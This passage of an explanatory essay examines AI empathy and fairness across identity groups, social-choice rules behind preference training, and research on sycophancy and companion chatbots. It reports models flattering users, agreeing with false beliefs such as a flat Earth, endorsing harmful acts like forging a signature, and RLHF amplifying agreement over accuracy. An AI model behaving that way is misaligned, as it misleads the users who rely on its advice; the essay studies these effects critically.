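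On basic safety, the models treated groups almost equally. Refusal rates for marginalised and majority identities differed by at most 2 percentage points in all but one comparison, and in that one, marginalised writers did not get more refusals. Each model also recognised suicide risk and offered crisis resources about equally often for both groups.

But some models explained the distress differently depending on the writer's identity. When a writer mentioned a marginalised identity, Gemini blamed the distress on it in 4.6 per cent of replies on one dataset and 8.7 per cent on the other, although the posts made no such connection. For majority identities, the figures were 0.5 and 0.3 per cent. Qwen's results were nearly the same, and the other four models showed smaller differences or almost none. This happened most often to immigrants, whose status Gemini blamed in 14 and 34 per cent of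 replies. In one pair of replies, a model mentioned "financial worries" to a white writer and "your immigration status" to an immigrant who had written the same post about rent.

Goel and colleagues call this "compassionate othering", a term from research on how medical students wrote about a refugee patient. It resembles Byrnes's second failure, because the reply is sympathetic but responds to a category instead of the person. If the son in the dialysis case mentioned his religion, a model might attribute his grief to religious guilt when he is grieving because he is about to lose his mother. Such a guess can be right, and some people might feel understood. The researchers did not ask the writers whether they did, or score the replies for empathy. Instructions developed with a clinician cut the rate across all models to 0.8 per cent or less, but also made the models engage less with people's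 identities in general.

### Playing a member of a group

Models can reproduce human partiality much more strongly when they play a person. In *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025) told four open models to play a character, such as "a white person". The models then read 6,050 short accounts, such as one by someone who felt sad after job rejections, and rated the intensity of the writer's emotion from 0 to 100. The researchers varied the race, nationality or religion of both the character and the writer.

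The gap score is the average rating when the two characters share a group minus the average when they do not, in standard deviations of that model's average ratings. Across categories and prompts, it averaged 2.11 for Llama-3.1-8B, 1.20 for Qwen-2-7B, 0.77 for Mistral-7B and 0.13 for Llama-3.1-70B. Because each model has its own standard deviation, a high score can come from a small but consistent difference. But the difference was large for Llama-3.1-8B, whose gap for race with the basic prompt was 1.73, or about 27 points on the 100-point scale. That model gave its lowest rating for any pair of nationalities when a Palestinian character judged an Israeli's feelings, which fits Byrnes's account of how people respond to enemies.

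These results show that a model has learned how much people can favour their own group, but not that it does the same when it speaks as an ordinary assistant. Stricter instructions to stay in character widened the gap in Llama-3.1-8B. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B showed little gap, and for religion it sometimes rated the out-group's emotions higher. The risk is greatest for products that give a model an identity, such as a companion app whose character has a nationality.

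### One victim or many

Raiyan tested Bloom's point about numbers on 16 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In nearly 52,000 trials, the models read about a humanitarian crisis and decided how much of a hypothetical $5 to give. On average, they favoured a single described victim over a group described in statistics by 0.22 standard deviations, about twice the human average. Results ranged across models from 1.56 standard deviations in favour of the individual to 0.85 in favour of the group. Models specialised for reasoning tended to favour the group. The models showed only marginal bias towards cultural in-groups.

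Asking models to think step by step raised the average preference for the individual from 0.15 to 0.41. Only telling them to reason in utilitarian terms, aiming for the greatest total benefit, reliably removed that preference. When models reason, they can apparently find arguments for helping the person in the story as easily as arguments for counting lives. A developer who wants Bloom's rational compassion would have to specify a moral principle as well as ask for reasoning, and many people reject the utilitarian one.

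### Warmth in Hindi, rigour in Russian

A model that is warmer to some groups than to others may be treating them unequally or adapting to what they want. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) shows how hard it can be to tell which. The company sampled 309,815 conversations, spread evenly over three Claude models and 20 languages, in which users had asked for something with no single right answer. Claude itself labelled which of 339 values each response expressed, and a statistical method reduced these labels to four scales. One scale runs from warmth, which includes encouragement, to rigour, which includes accuracy.

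Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. The researchers adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, so different requests are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The four scales together capture only 15 per cent of the variation in Claude's values, so they leave much about any single conversation unexplained. Anthropic does not know what caused the differences between languages, but possible causes include less training data in some languages, or data from different kinds of writing.

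The case for adapting replies to each language is that norms of politeness differ. Criticism that sounds businesslike in Russian could sound contemptuous in Hindi, so giving both readers the same reply, translated literally, might treat them less equally than giving them different replies. But the scale covers more than tone, because at its rigorous end Claude challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence, and it tended to do less of this when it was warmer. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of how good it is. Both of them need to know if the plan will run out of money.

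Adaptation also has to fit the person. Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, gave four models 300 first-person accounts of emotional experiences and described the user with 315 combinations of age, gender and culture. When the description named only a culture, the models attributed weaker emotions to users from Confucian cultures, and their replies to these users scored lower for empathy than replies to any other group. One model used words such as "filial" and "piety" especially often in replies to these users. The models also assumed that these users felt less anger, which contradicted the survey data the researchers used for comparison. Adaptation failed in this case because the cultural label made the models less accurate about people's feelings.

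Malik and colleagues ask whether equal empathy requires the same reply for everyone. It probably doesn't, if the replies differ only in manner and the person can ask for something else. A Hindi speaker who wants blunt criticism of the business plan should be able to get it, and one who prefers gentleness should still be told about the financial shortfall. Anthropic has not yet established which differences users want, and proposes asking them about their wellbeing, their trust in Claude and the quality of Claude's decisions. Whether readers in both languages notice the shortfall in time to act would be a better test of the feedback than its warmth.

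## Choosing an action when groups' values conflict

An assistant could know exactly how much each group's members value every outcome and still not know what to do. Suppose a town can pay for only one winter festival and asks an assistant which to hold. Group A makes up 60 per cent of the town and group B 40 per cent. Option X is A's traditional festival, Z is B's, and Y is a new festival that both groups would enjoy. The assistant knows how good each option would be for each group's members, on a scale from 0 to 10.

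| Option | Each member of A | Each member of B | Average | Group that does worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Y | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Z | 0 | 10 | 4 | 0 |

In majority votes between two options at a time, X beats both Y and Z by 60 to 40. The Borda count gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option. In a town of 100 people, X gets 2 × 60 = 120 points, Y gets 100 and Z gets 80, so X wins again. But Y has the highest average and leaves the worse-off group better off than X or Z would.

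If A's scores double, X is worth 20 to A's members and Y is worth 14. The averages become 12 for X and 11.2 for Y, so the highest-average rule switches to X. The two voting rules still pick X because nobody's ranking has changed, and the worst-case rule still picks Y.

Knowing more about what A and B want would not show which rule to use. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, every rule that works from rankings alone breaks at least one of a few modest conditions. One is that no single person dictates the result, and another is that the choice between X and Y does not depend on how people rank Z.

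### What pooled preference training chooses

Developers who train a model on people's choices between replies adopt a rule of this kind, often without meaning to. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when standard training fits one set of scores to everyone's choices, the scores rank the replies in the same order as the Borda count. Training stops when each reply's predicted rate of winning comparisons matches its real rate, so a reply that wins more often must get a higher score.

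If the three festivals were replies, people would choose X in 60 per cent of its comparisons, Y in 50 per cent and Z in 40 per cent. The fitted scores would be about 0.27, 0 and −0.27. The next stage of training can turn these small gaps into large ones. If the model starts out equally likely to recommend each festival, and training makes the probabilities proportional to exp(10 × score), it will recommend X about 93 per cent of the time.

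The proof assumes that comparisons are unlimited, that every pair is equally likely to be compared, and that each reply's score can be set independently. Real systems compute all their scores with one set of parameters, so changing one score changes others. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe a proof that such a system can rank a reply below one that every rater likes less. They also note that many developers first reduce the ratings of each pair to a majority verdict. This produces a different rule, which ranks replies by how many majority contests they win, but it also picks X here.

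Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring compromises over divisive options, but it does so only sometimes. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Blue is the majority's favourite, but red wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6 because nobody ranks it last. In the festival case, nobody ranks Y last either, but it loses to an option that gives B nothing.

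The result can also depend on which other options are in the pool. Suppose the council adds a fourth option, the same shared festival a week later, which everyone ranks just below Y. Y now wins two-thirds of its comparisons and X still wins 60 per cent, so the Borda count switches to Y, although nobody has changed their mind about X, Y or Z. This is a practical problem because language models often produce many versions of one answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to replies with many near-copies, but developers have to decide how similar two replies must be to count as copies.

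Raters may also have a reason to lie. If everyone in B claims to prefer Y to Z, Y gets 140 points and wins, and B's members get 7 each instead of 0. If A's members expect this, they can claim to like Y least, and X wins again.

### What comparisons leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, financial aid for poorer students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This saves most users a little time, but some poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

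The comparisons record how many people prefer each answer, but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. The festival case shows why, because doubling A's scores changes which option has the highest average without changing any choice between two options.

When people sometimes choose the option they like less, their choices reveal a little about how strongly they prefer one option to another, because they make fewer mistakes when the difference is large. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much a method can lose because it has so little information about the strength of preferences. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit the method achieves. Suppose benefits run from 0 to 1, and people choose a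 reply worth 1 over a reply worth 0 about 98 per cent of the time. With one comparison per person, the best possible distortion is about 2.07, so no method can guarantee even half of the best average.

Researchers disagree about how badly ordinary training performs. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues report the earlier finding that its distortion can grow exponentially as people choose more consistently. Their own paper, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, nevertheless calls ordinary training "a decent utilitarian aligner", meaning it does reasonably well at raising average benefit. The paper focuses on the mismatch between the replies people compare and the replies the model gave before this training.

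### Training for the group that does worst

Developers can instead train a model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) first infers hidden groups and their scores, then trains the model to raise the average score of whichever group currently has the lowest. For the festivals, this rule picks Y.

Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a minimum gap between how well a model trained on pooled preferences serves a group and how well a model trained for that group alone would. This minimum grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the population falls. In one experiment with film reviews, the majority wanted positive text and a minority wanted short text. The pooled model wrote very positive text and ignored length.

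A drawback of worst-case training is that it ignores the size of each group. If B were one family in a town of 10,000 people, the rule would still choose Y, even though nearly everyone else would get 7 instead of 10. The choice also depends on which groups the program finds. If it identified a group of a few residents who dislike all festivals and get 0 from each, the three options would tie.

A system can avoid the conflict when people don't have to share one answer. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train a single model whose answers depend on which groups a user belongs to, even when the groups overlap. They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. For each group, they divided the benefit of the best single policy for that group by the benefit the group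 received, so lower is better. In the worst-served group, this ratio averaged 1.28 when everyone got the same policy and 1.08 when answers depended on the group. Choosing coffees at random gave 1.12, so the shared policy served its worst-off group worse than random choice did.

Everyone in the town has to accept the same festival, and a mother with kidney failure will either continue dialysis or stop, whatever her son and daughter believe.

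### Comparing one person's gains with another's

When A's scores double, it matters whether A's members really gain twice as much or just use bigger numbers. The average rule assumes that a gain of one point means the same for everyone. The worst-case rule assumes that people's overall levels are comparable. Suppose we add 8 to all of B's scores. Every average rises by 3.2, so Y still has the highest average. But the lowest score is now 8 under X and 7 under Y, so the worst-case choice changes to X.

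The economist John Harsanyi offered a way to make such comparisons in the 1950s. In his thought experiment, you choose for the town without knowing which resident you will be. You have an equal chance of being each one, and you would have that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. Under X you have a 60 per cent chance of getting 10 and a 40 per cent chance of getting 0, which is worth 6 on average, while Y gives you 7 for certain. Harsanyi argued that a rational person chooses the gamble with the highest expected utility, so an impartial person should choose the option with the highest average utility. To do this, you have to judge whether you would rather be a member of B at A's festival or a member of A at the shared one. Harsanyi thought people would ultimately agree on such judgements because the same psychological laws apply to everyone, so anyone with your body and upbringing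 would want what you want.

The philosopher John Rawls objected to the gamble, arguing that people who did not know their place in society, and had no basis for estimating the odds, would protect themselves against the worst position. He also objected that averaging treats one person's loss and another's gain as if they happened within a single life. Amartya Sen argued that Harsanyi's utilities describe how people choose between gambles, and that a cautious person and a bold one may choose differently even if they would enjoy the festival equally.

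It is also unclear how far anyone can set aside their own values. The dialysis patient's son can imagine having his sister's upbringing and therefore her opinions. But he thinks those opinions are mistaken, so he may judge that being her would be a misfortune, however content she feels. His sister may think the same about him. They could understand each other perfectly and still disagree about whose life goes better.

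The economist Ken Binmore distinguishes sympathetic preferences from empathetic ones. A sympathetic preference is caring how you fare, as a parent wants a child to be happy. An empathetic preference is a comparison between positions, such as preferring to be you at the shared festival over being me at the traditional one. Someone can make this comparison without caring about you. In the two-player games, the weight λ expressed sympathy, but the designer had already made the empathetic comparison by putting both players' points on the same scale.

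Binmore thinks societies evolve shared standards of comparison because people need them to settle everyday questions of fairness. He doesn't claim that empathetic preferences reveal a fact about welfare. He argues that Harsanyi's average makes sense if some authority can enforce the agreement. If people have to keep to it voluntarily, he expects a more equal division, because those who do badly would otherwise reopen the bargain.

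Such standards may have formed under unequal power. If B's members have learned over generations to expect little, a shared standard may give their losses too little weight. Binmore's account explains why one society might share a standard, but it gives less reason to expect the whole world to share one, which is a further difficulty for an assistant used in many countries.

### Asking the people concerned

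Rules for combining preferences treat the options and the preferences as fixed, but discussion can change both. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

Groups of about five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The members did not speak to one another, and each privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system then used these predicted rankings as votes in a simulated election, under a rule that near-identical drafts cannot distort. Members ranked the resulting statements, criticised the winner, and ranked a set of revised versions.

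An earlier version of the system used the predicted strength of each person's approval. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, a follow-up essay, calls it questionable to compare the strength of different people's preferences directly, and warns that people could gain influence by exaggerating theirs. Rankings avoid both problems, but they don't record how strong each preference is, which the average rule needs.

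In one experiment, a member of each of 75 groups acted as a human mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the statement that the other members preferred. The mediators had some training but were not professionals. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 per cent of the time. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no more likely to include the minority's view.

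Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side of a question. Agreement rose by about 8 points after AI mediation, but did not rise when people only read and rated each other's opinions. Views converged similarly in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the procedure may matter more than the AI.

The results for people with minority opinions were mixed. On average, they made up 29 per cent of a divided group. A comparison of the texts suggested that minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the statements revised after members' criticisms. But people's own views moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent.

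The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the British population on age, ethnicity, region and other characteristics. Participants' views moved in a common direction on five of nine questions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country, for example, rose from 39 to 51 per cent, while views on Brexit did not change.

The system does not check facts, so a group with false beliefs may agree on a false statement. Participants also never meet. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic discussion, and the follow-up essay accepts that in-person dialogue may build trust and empathy that private mediation does not. In the dialysis case, the mother, son and daughter might all endorse a statement that she should be free of pain and that nobody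 should feel guilty. That would not settle whether she should stop treatment, and they might need to hear the statement from one another.

The essay also considers much larger groups, such as a thousand residents split into 100 tables of ten. The system would look for common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters. The essay says this needs testing and that a search for wide approval could produce bland statements. A minority spread evenly across the town would also be outnumbered at every table, so small losses of its views at each stage could add up.

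### A constitution from the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI system should follow. They wanted to write a public version of the constitution, the document of principles Anthropic uses to train its models. Participants voted on one another's proposals through Polis, an online platform that groups people by how they vote.

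The organisers favoured proposals that had support in every opinion group. One measure of this support multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. A proposal accepted by 95 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another scores 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19, while one accepted by 65 per cent of both scores 0.42. Multiplying the festival scores in the same way gives 49 for Y and 0 for X and Z. Doubling A's scores doesn't change this order, but the result still depends on where zero falls on each group's scale.

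The public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's by roughly half. A small model trained on the public constitution was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less social bias on a standard test. This is evidence that developers can use public input without making a model worse. But the method leaves out proposals that divide people, such as competing statements about whether AI should put individual liberty or the common good first, so the resulting constitution gives the least guidance on the strongest disagreements between groups.

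### What respect adds to counting

In the dialysis case, the mother should make the decision, rather than putting it to a vote among the three family members. Her son and daughter have strong preferences and both deserve a hearing, but the decision is about her body and her life. Respecting people includes giving them authority over some decisions, even when the combined preferences of everyone involved favour a different choice.

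The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that some preferences should not count in the usual way because they concern what other people get. Suppose A's members would enjoy the traditional and shared festivals equally, at 7 points each, but get 3 more points from X because they know B has no festival to enjoy. Without those 3 points, A has no preference between X and Y, and Y wins under all four rules. In practice, people's preferences about their own lives are hard to separate from their preferences about other people's. The son's wish that his mother continue treatment concerns her life, but also his own grief and his duty to God.

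Respect also affects how an assistant justifies its advice. If it told the son that nobody owes God more suffering, it would be giving his sister's reason, which he cannot accept without giving up his faith. It could instead say that the decision is his mother's, and that nobody has asked her whether she feels like a burden. Rawls thought people should justify a shared society's basic rules with reasons of this kind, which citizens of different faiths could accept. Some religious critics reply that they would have to give up more than secular people, because they would have to leave out the reason they consider most important. Rawls's proposal concerned political institutions, so a family can still talk about God. The assistant could explain the son's religious reasons accurately without making them the basis of its advice to everyone.

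Sometimes the best course is to let people live differently. If the mother chooses to stop, her son could decline to take part in the arrangements and still sit with her, and a priest could visit. If the town can afford two small festivals, each group can keep its own.

Equal respect for groups' values has a limit when one group's values deny another's standing. An assistant can respect both the son and his sister even though he thinks she is wrong about God. But if A's members believed that B's should have no say in the town's affairs, an assistant that gave this belief equal weight would help to exclude B from the process meant to treat the groups equally. It could still describe the belief to someone who wanted to understand it. Many cases fall between these two. A community might give its elders authority over its members, and whether that denies anyone's standing may depend on whether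 members can object or leave.

### Whether the limit is universal

A relativist would object that equal standing is itself a value of particular societies, and that no one can impose it on others from a neutral position. A few technology companies that built it into their products would then be spreading their own morality while presenting it as neutral. The concern is reasonable, since powerful societies have often presented their customs as universal truths. But relativism does not show that an assistant should defer to each group's customs, because toleration is also a value of particular societies. Nor does it settle who speaks for a group. The daughter grew up in the same religion as her brother but never shared the elders' account of its values.

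Universalists have some evidence of shared morality. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and two colleagues examined ethnographic records from 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, including helping relatives, returning favours and dividing resources fairly. People regarded the behaviour as good in 961 of 962 observations. This counts against the strongest claims about how much moralities differ, but the agreement is too general to settle many disputes. A and B can both believe in fair division while A says the larger group should have its festival and B says nobody should be left out.

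### Agreement on principles

Contractualists look for principles that people with different values could accept. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. One simple way to apply this to the festivals is to compare individual complaints. Each member of B would lose 7 points under X compared with Y, while each member of A would lose only 3 under Y compared with X. B's members have the stronger complaint, so X is easier to reject.

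Like worst-case training, this comparison ignores how many people are in each group. Contractualists disagree about whether numbers should matter, and many people would think it strange to ignore them completely. The comparison also depends on the scale. If A's scores tripled, its members' complaint against Y would be 9, and they would have the stronger case. In Scanlon's own theory, people's reasons matter as well as the size of their losses, so a wish to exclude B can count as no reason at all. That makes the theory better suited to questions of respect, but harder to turn into a formula a machine could use.

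Some philosophers have proposed this approach for AI. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. A family might never agree about God, for instance, but still agree on how a hospital mediator should behave. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling proposed in 2025 that alignment should rest on a fair process that people could accept as legitimate while still disagreeing about values.

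### Conflict as a permanent condition

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) doubts that a fair process can settle which action to take when values conflict. The argument draws on the economic idea of an agent that acts on behalf of principals. An AI system has many principals, and its behaviour may suit some and not others. The dialysis family's assistant, for example, might answer to the mother, her children, the hospital, the developer and a regulator. LaCroix concludes that nobody can say whether a system is aligned without saying for whom, how closely, and with what trade-offs.

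On this account, misalignment can arise in three ways. The system's formal objective may be a poor stand-in for what people want, people may be unable to see or check what the system does, or the principals may want incompatible things. Fixing one of these problems does not fix the others. Even if the family agreed on a fair procedure, the assistant might still follow a badly chosen measure of the mother's comfort, and the family might be unable to tell. LaCroix also doubts that any real procedure is completely fair, because developers know more and have more power than the people their systems affect.

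LaCroix expects the problem to grow as systems become more general and reach more people. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is comparatively easy to align because its task is narrow and few people's values conflict over it, whereas a general assistant serves people who disagree about many more things. LaCroix presents this as a structural claim, not a theorem, and does not measure the effect. More capable systems could also get better at finding options like Y that reduce a conflict, so the overall trend is uncertain.

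LaCroix therefore treats alignment as continuing governance through audits, public consultation, regulators and ways for affected people to challenge decisions. This persuasively explains why no training method can complete alignment, but it gives less help to an assistant that has to answer the family tonight. A regulator that consults A and B also still has to choose a rule, whether that is counting how many people favour each option, comparing losses or protecting the group that does worst. However, B's members can appeal against a regulator's decision or campaign to change its rule, which they cannot do if they never learn that a rule was set for them in training.

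## The difference between pleasing people and serving their welfare

Training on people's ratings favours replies that people like, whether or not those replies help them. This can lead to sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear, including agreeing with their false beliefs. In the dialysis case, a sycophantic assistant could tell the son that he is right to resist his mother's wish, and tell the daughter that he is being cruel. Both would probably rate the replies highly, but their mother, whose life is at stake, might never rate them.

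### How ratings come to reward agreement

Preference training fits scores to raters' choices between replies, so if raters favour agreement, replies that agree will score higher. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reviews the evidence that raters do favour it. One team found in existing preference data that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched a user's views. Another found that sycophancy tends to increase with model size, possibly because larger models are better at working out what a user believes, which a model has to do before it can agree.

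*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how training on people's ratings, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), magnifies this tendency. Roughly, RLHF makes a model more sycophantic if its replies that endorse a user's belief score higher on average than its other replies.

Suppose a patient wrongly believes that a herbal tea protects her kidneys. At first, the model agrees with her 30 per cent of the time and corrects her 70 per cent. Raters choose the agreeing reply in 60 per cent of comparisons, so under the usual model of choice it scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the correction. If training multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(5 × score) and rescales the results, the odds of agreement become (0.3/0.7) × 1.5⁵ ≈ 3.25. The model now agrees with her about 76 per cent of the time, although only a modest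 majority of raters favoured agreement and the calculation took no account of what happens to her kidneys.

Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the score of replies that agree with the user by just enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. In this example, a penalty of 0.41 would bring agreement back to 30 per cent. But the developer has to know which replies endorse a mistake, which is easy enough for a claim about herbal tea but much harder when a user says that her brother is being cruel.

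### Training a model to sound warm

A model can also become more sycophantic without any ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models (Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama) to sound warmer. They told GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations with more empathy, informality and validation, while preserving the meaning and the facts. After two passes of training on the rewritten replies, all five models sounded much warmer.

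The researchers then tested the original and warm models on trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical knowledge. The original models gave wrong answers 4 to 35 per cent of the time, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were higher on every task, by 8.6 percentage points on medical knowledge, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia.

The researchers also added personal remarks or mistaken beliefs to the questions. In one example, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. A warm model sympathises, then adds, "You're right, the Earth is flat!" The table gives estimates from several separate analyses of how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

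| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The gap did not change significantly when users expressed anger, happiness or closeness to the model. The extra errors were therefore most common among users who sounded sad, and these users may most need accurate advice.

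Four checks make it likely that warmth itself caused the extra errors. First, the warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model did worse on general knowledge, and they refused harmful requests about as often. Second, a gap of 7.0 points remained after adjusting for the warm models' shorter replies. Third, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the warm models' errors. Fourth, instructing models to be warm had similar effects, though smaller and less consistent.

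The rewritten replies might have contained new mistakes, and the researchers checked only 50 of them against the originals. But GPT-4o also wrote the cold versions, and those did little harm.

The study trained models to use a warm style but did not reward them for how users fared afterwards, so it did not train concern. The results show that developers cannot assume a change of tone will leave accuracy unchanged, but they do not show that a model with real concern would be less accurate. A friend who cared about a sad person with chest pains would presumably be more careful about the medical facts.

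Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn the trade-off between warmth and honesty from human writing, in which people often soften hard truths or tell white lies to protect a relationship. They propose training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but nobody yet knows whether this would keep models both warm and honest.

### Advice that takes the user's side

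Many questions about personal life have no agreed answer, so researchers need a way to detect sycophancy that doesn't depend on one. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared the replies of 11 models with people's judgements. The models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. This is probably a difference in percentage points, because the human rate was zero in one set of cases.

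That set came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts whose writers the community had judged to be at fault. The models still affirmed the writer in 51 per cent of cases. The forum has its own norms, but the result held up when the researchers used judgements from other people. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of a separate set of harmful actions, including forging a supervisor's signature.

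Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 1 point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Participants also wrote letters to the other person. Half of those in the sycophantic group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the others.

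Participants still preferred the sycophantic model, rating its replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality across the experiments. They were also about 13 per cent more willing to return to it for similar advice, and some described it as "objective" or "fair". A developer who relied on these ratings would conclude that it was the better adviser.

In one of the experiments, some replies had a warm, human tone and others a neutral, machine-like one. Tone made no significant difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. The affirmation changed their judgement with either tone.

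The main weakness is that the comparison model disapproved of participants' behaviour, so the experiments cannot show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral model because participants often read neutral replies as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral model, which presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In a side study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral model did. This suggests that criticism may explain part of the *Science* result. But both findings could be right, because blaming someone else differs from refusing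 to apologise.

### What happens over weeks and months

In their three-week main study, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with a chatbot held 12 conversations about personal problems, many of which involved doing something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone.

At the end of the study, people in the sycophantic group were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those in the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, and this seemed to explain much of the difference. However, they did not spend less time with others, feel less understood by them or become less humble about their own opinions, and their emotional wellbeing was no different.

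In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied emotional reliance on a larger scale. They made five versions of a Llama model by adding different amounts of a "steering vector", a set of numbers, to its internal activity. Adding the vector makes the model more inclined to befriend the user, for instance by joking, expressing emotions and talking about itself. Subtracting it makes the model colder and more formal. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

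Participants at first found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but the advantage had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. Attachment did not fade in the same way. People who used the friendlier versions felt sadder when conversations ended and were more inclined to seek AI companionship. About 23 per cent of all participants came to want contact more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one additional person developed this pattern for every 23 who used a friendlier version instead of a colder one.

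The friendlier versions had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing, and people did not find them more helpful. Their emotional appeal was strongest at the start, when developers usually collect ratings. Ratings from a first conversation therefore overestimate how much people will like such a model a month later.

Other randomised evidence also shows little sign of lasting benefit or severe harm. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found no significant effect on people's social health or relationships after 21 days. In another experiment, reported in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, daily contact with a randomly chosen human peer relieved loneliness more than daily contact with a supportive chatbot.

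Longer studies give more cause for concern, but they cannot establish what caused the changes. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Increased use of social chatbots predicted greater emotional isolation, measured by a single question, but did not significantly predict changes on a broader measure of social connection. People who felt less connected on the broader measure later used chatbots more, which suggests that loneliness at least sometimes leads to chatbot use.

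*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, for about a year. Sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants returned for the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but those who left may still have fared differently.

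Together, these studies suggest that a few weeks with a friendly or flattering chatbot can change what people want from it without making their lives measurably better. They don't show what happens over several years, or to people who are already unwell.

### Using someone's values to steer them

People who rely on a system also tell it more about themselves as they come to feel closer to it. In *Tailored to you* (2026), closeness and voluntary disclosure both rose over successive conversations, whichever version of the chatbot people used. A system could use these disclosures to work out what someone values.

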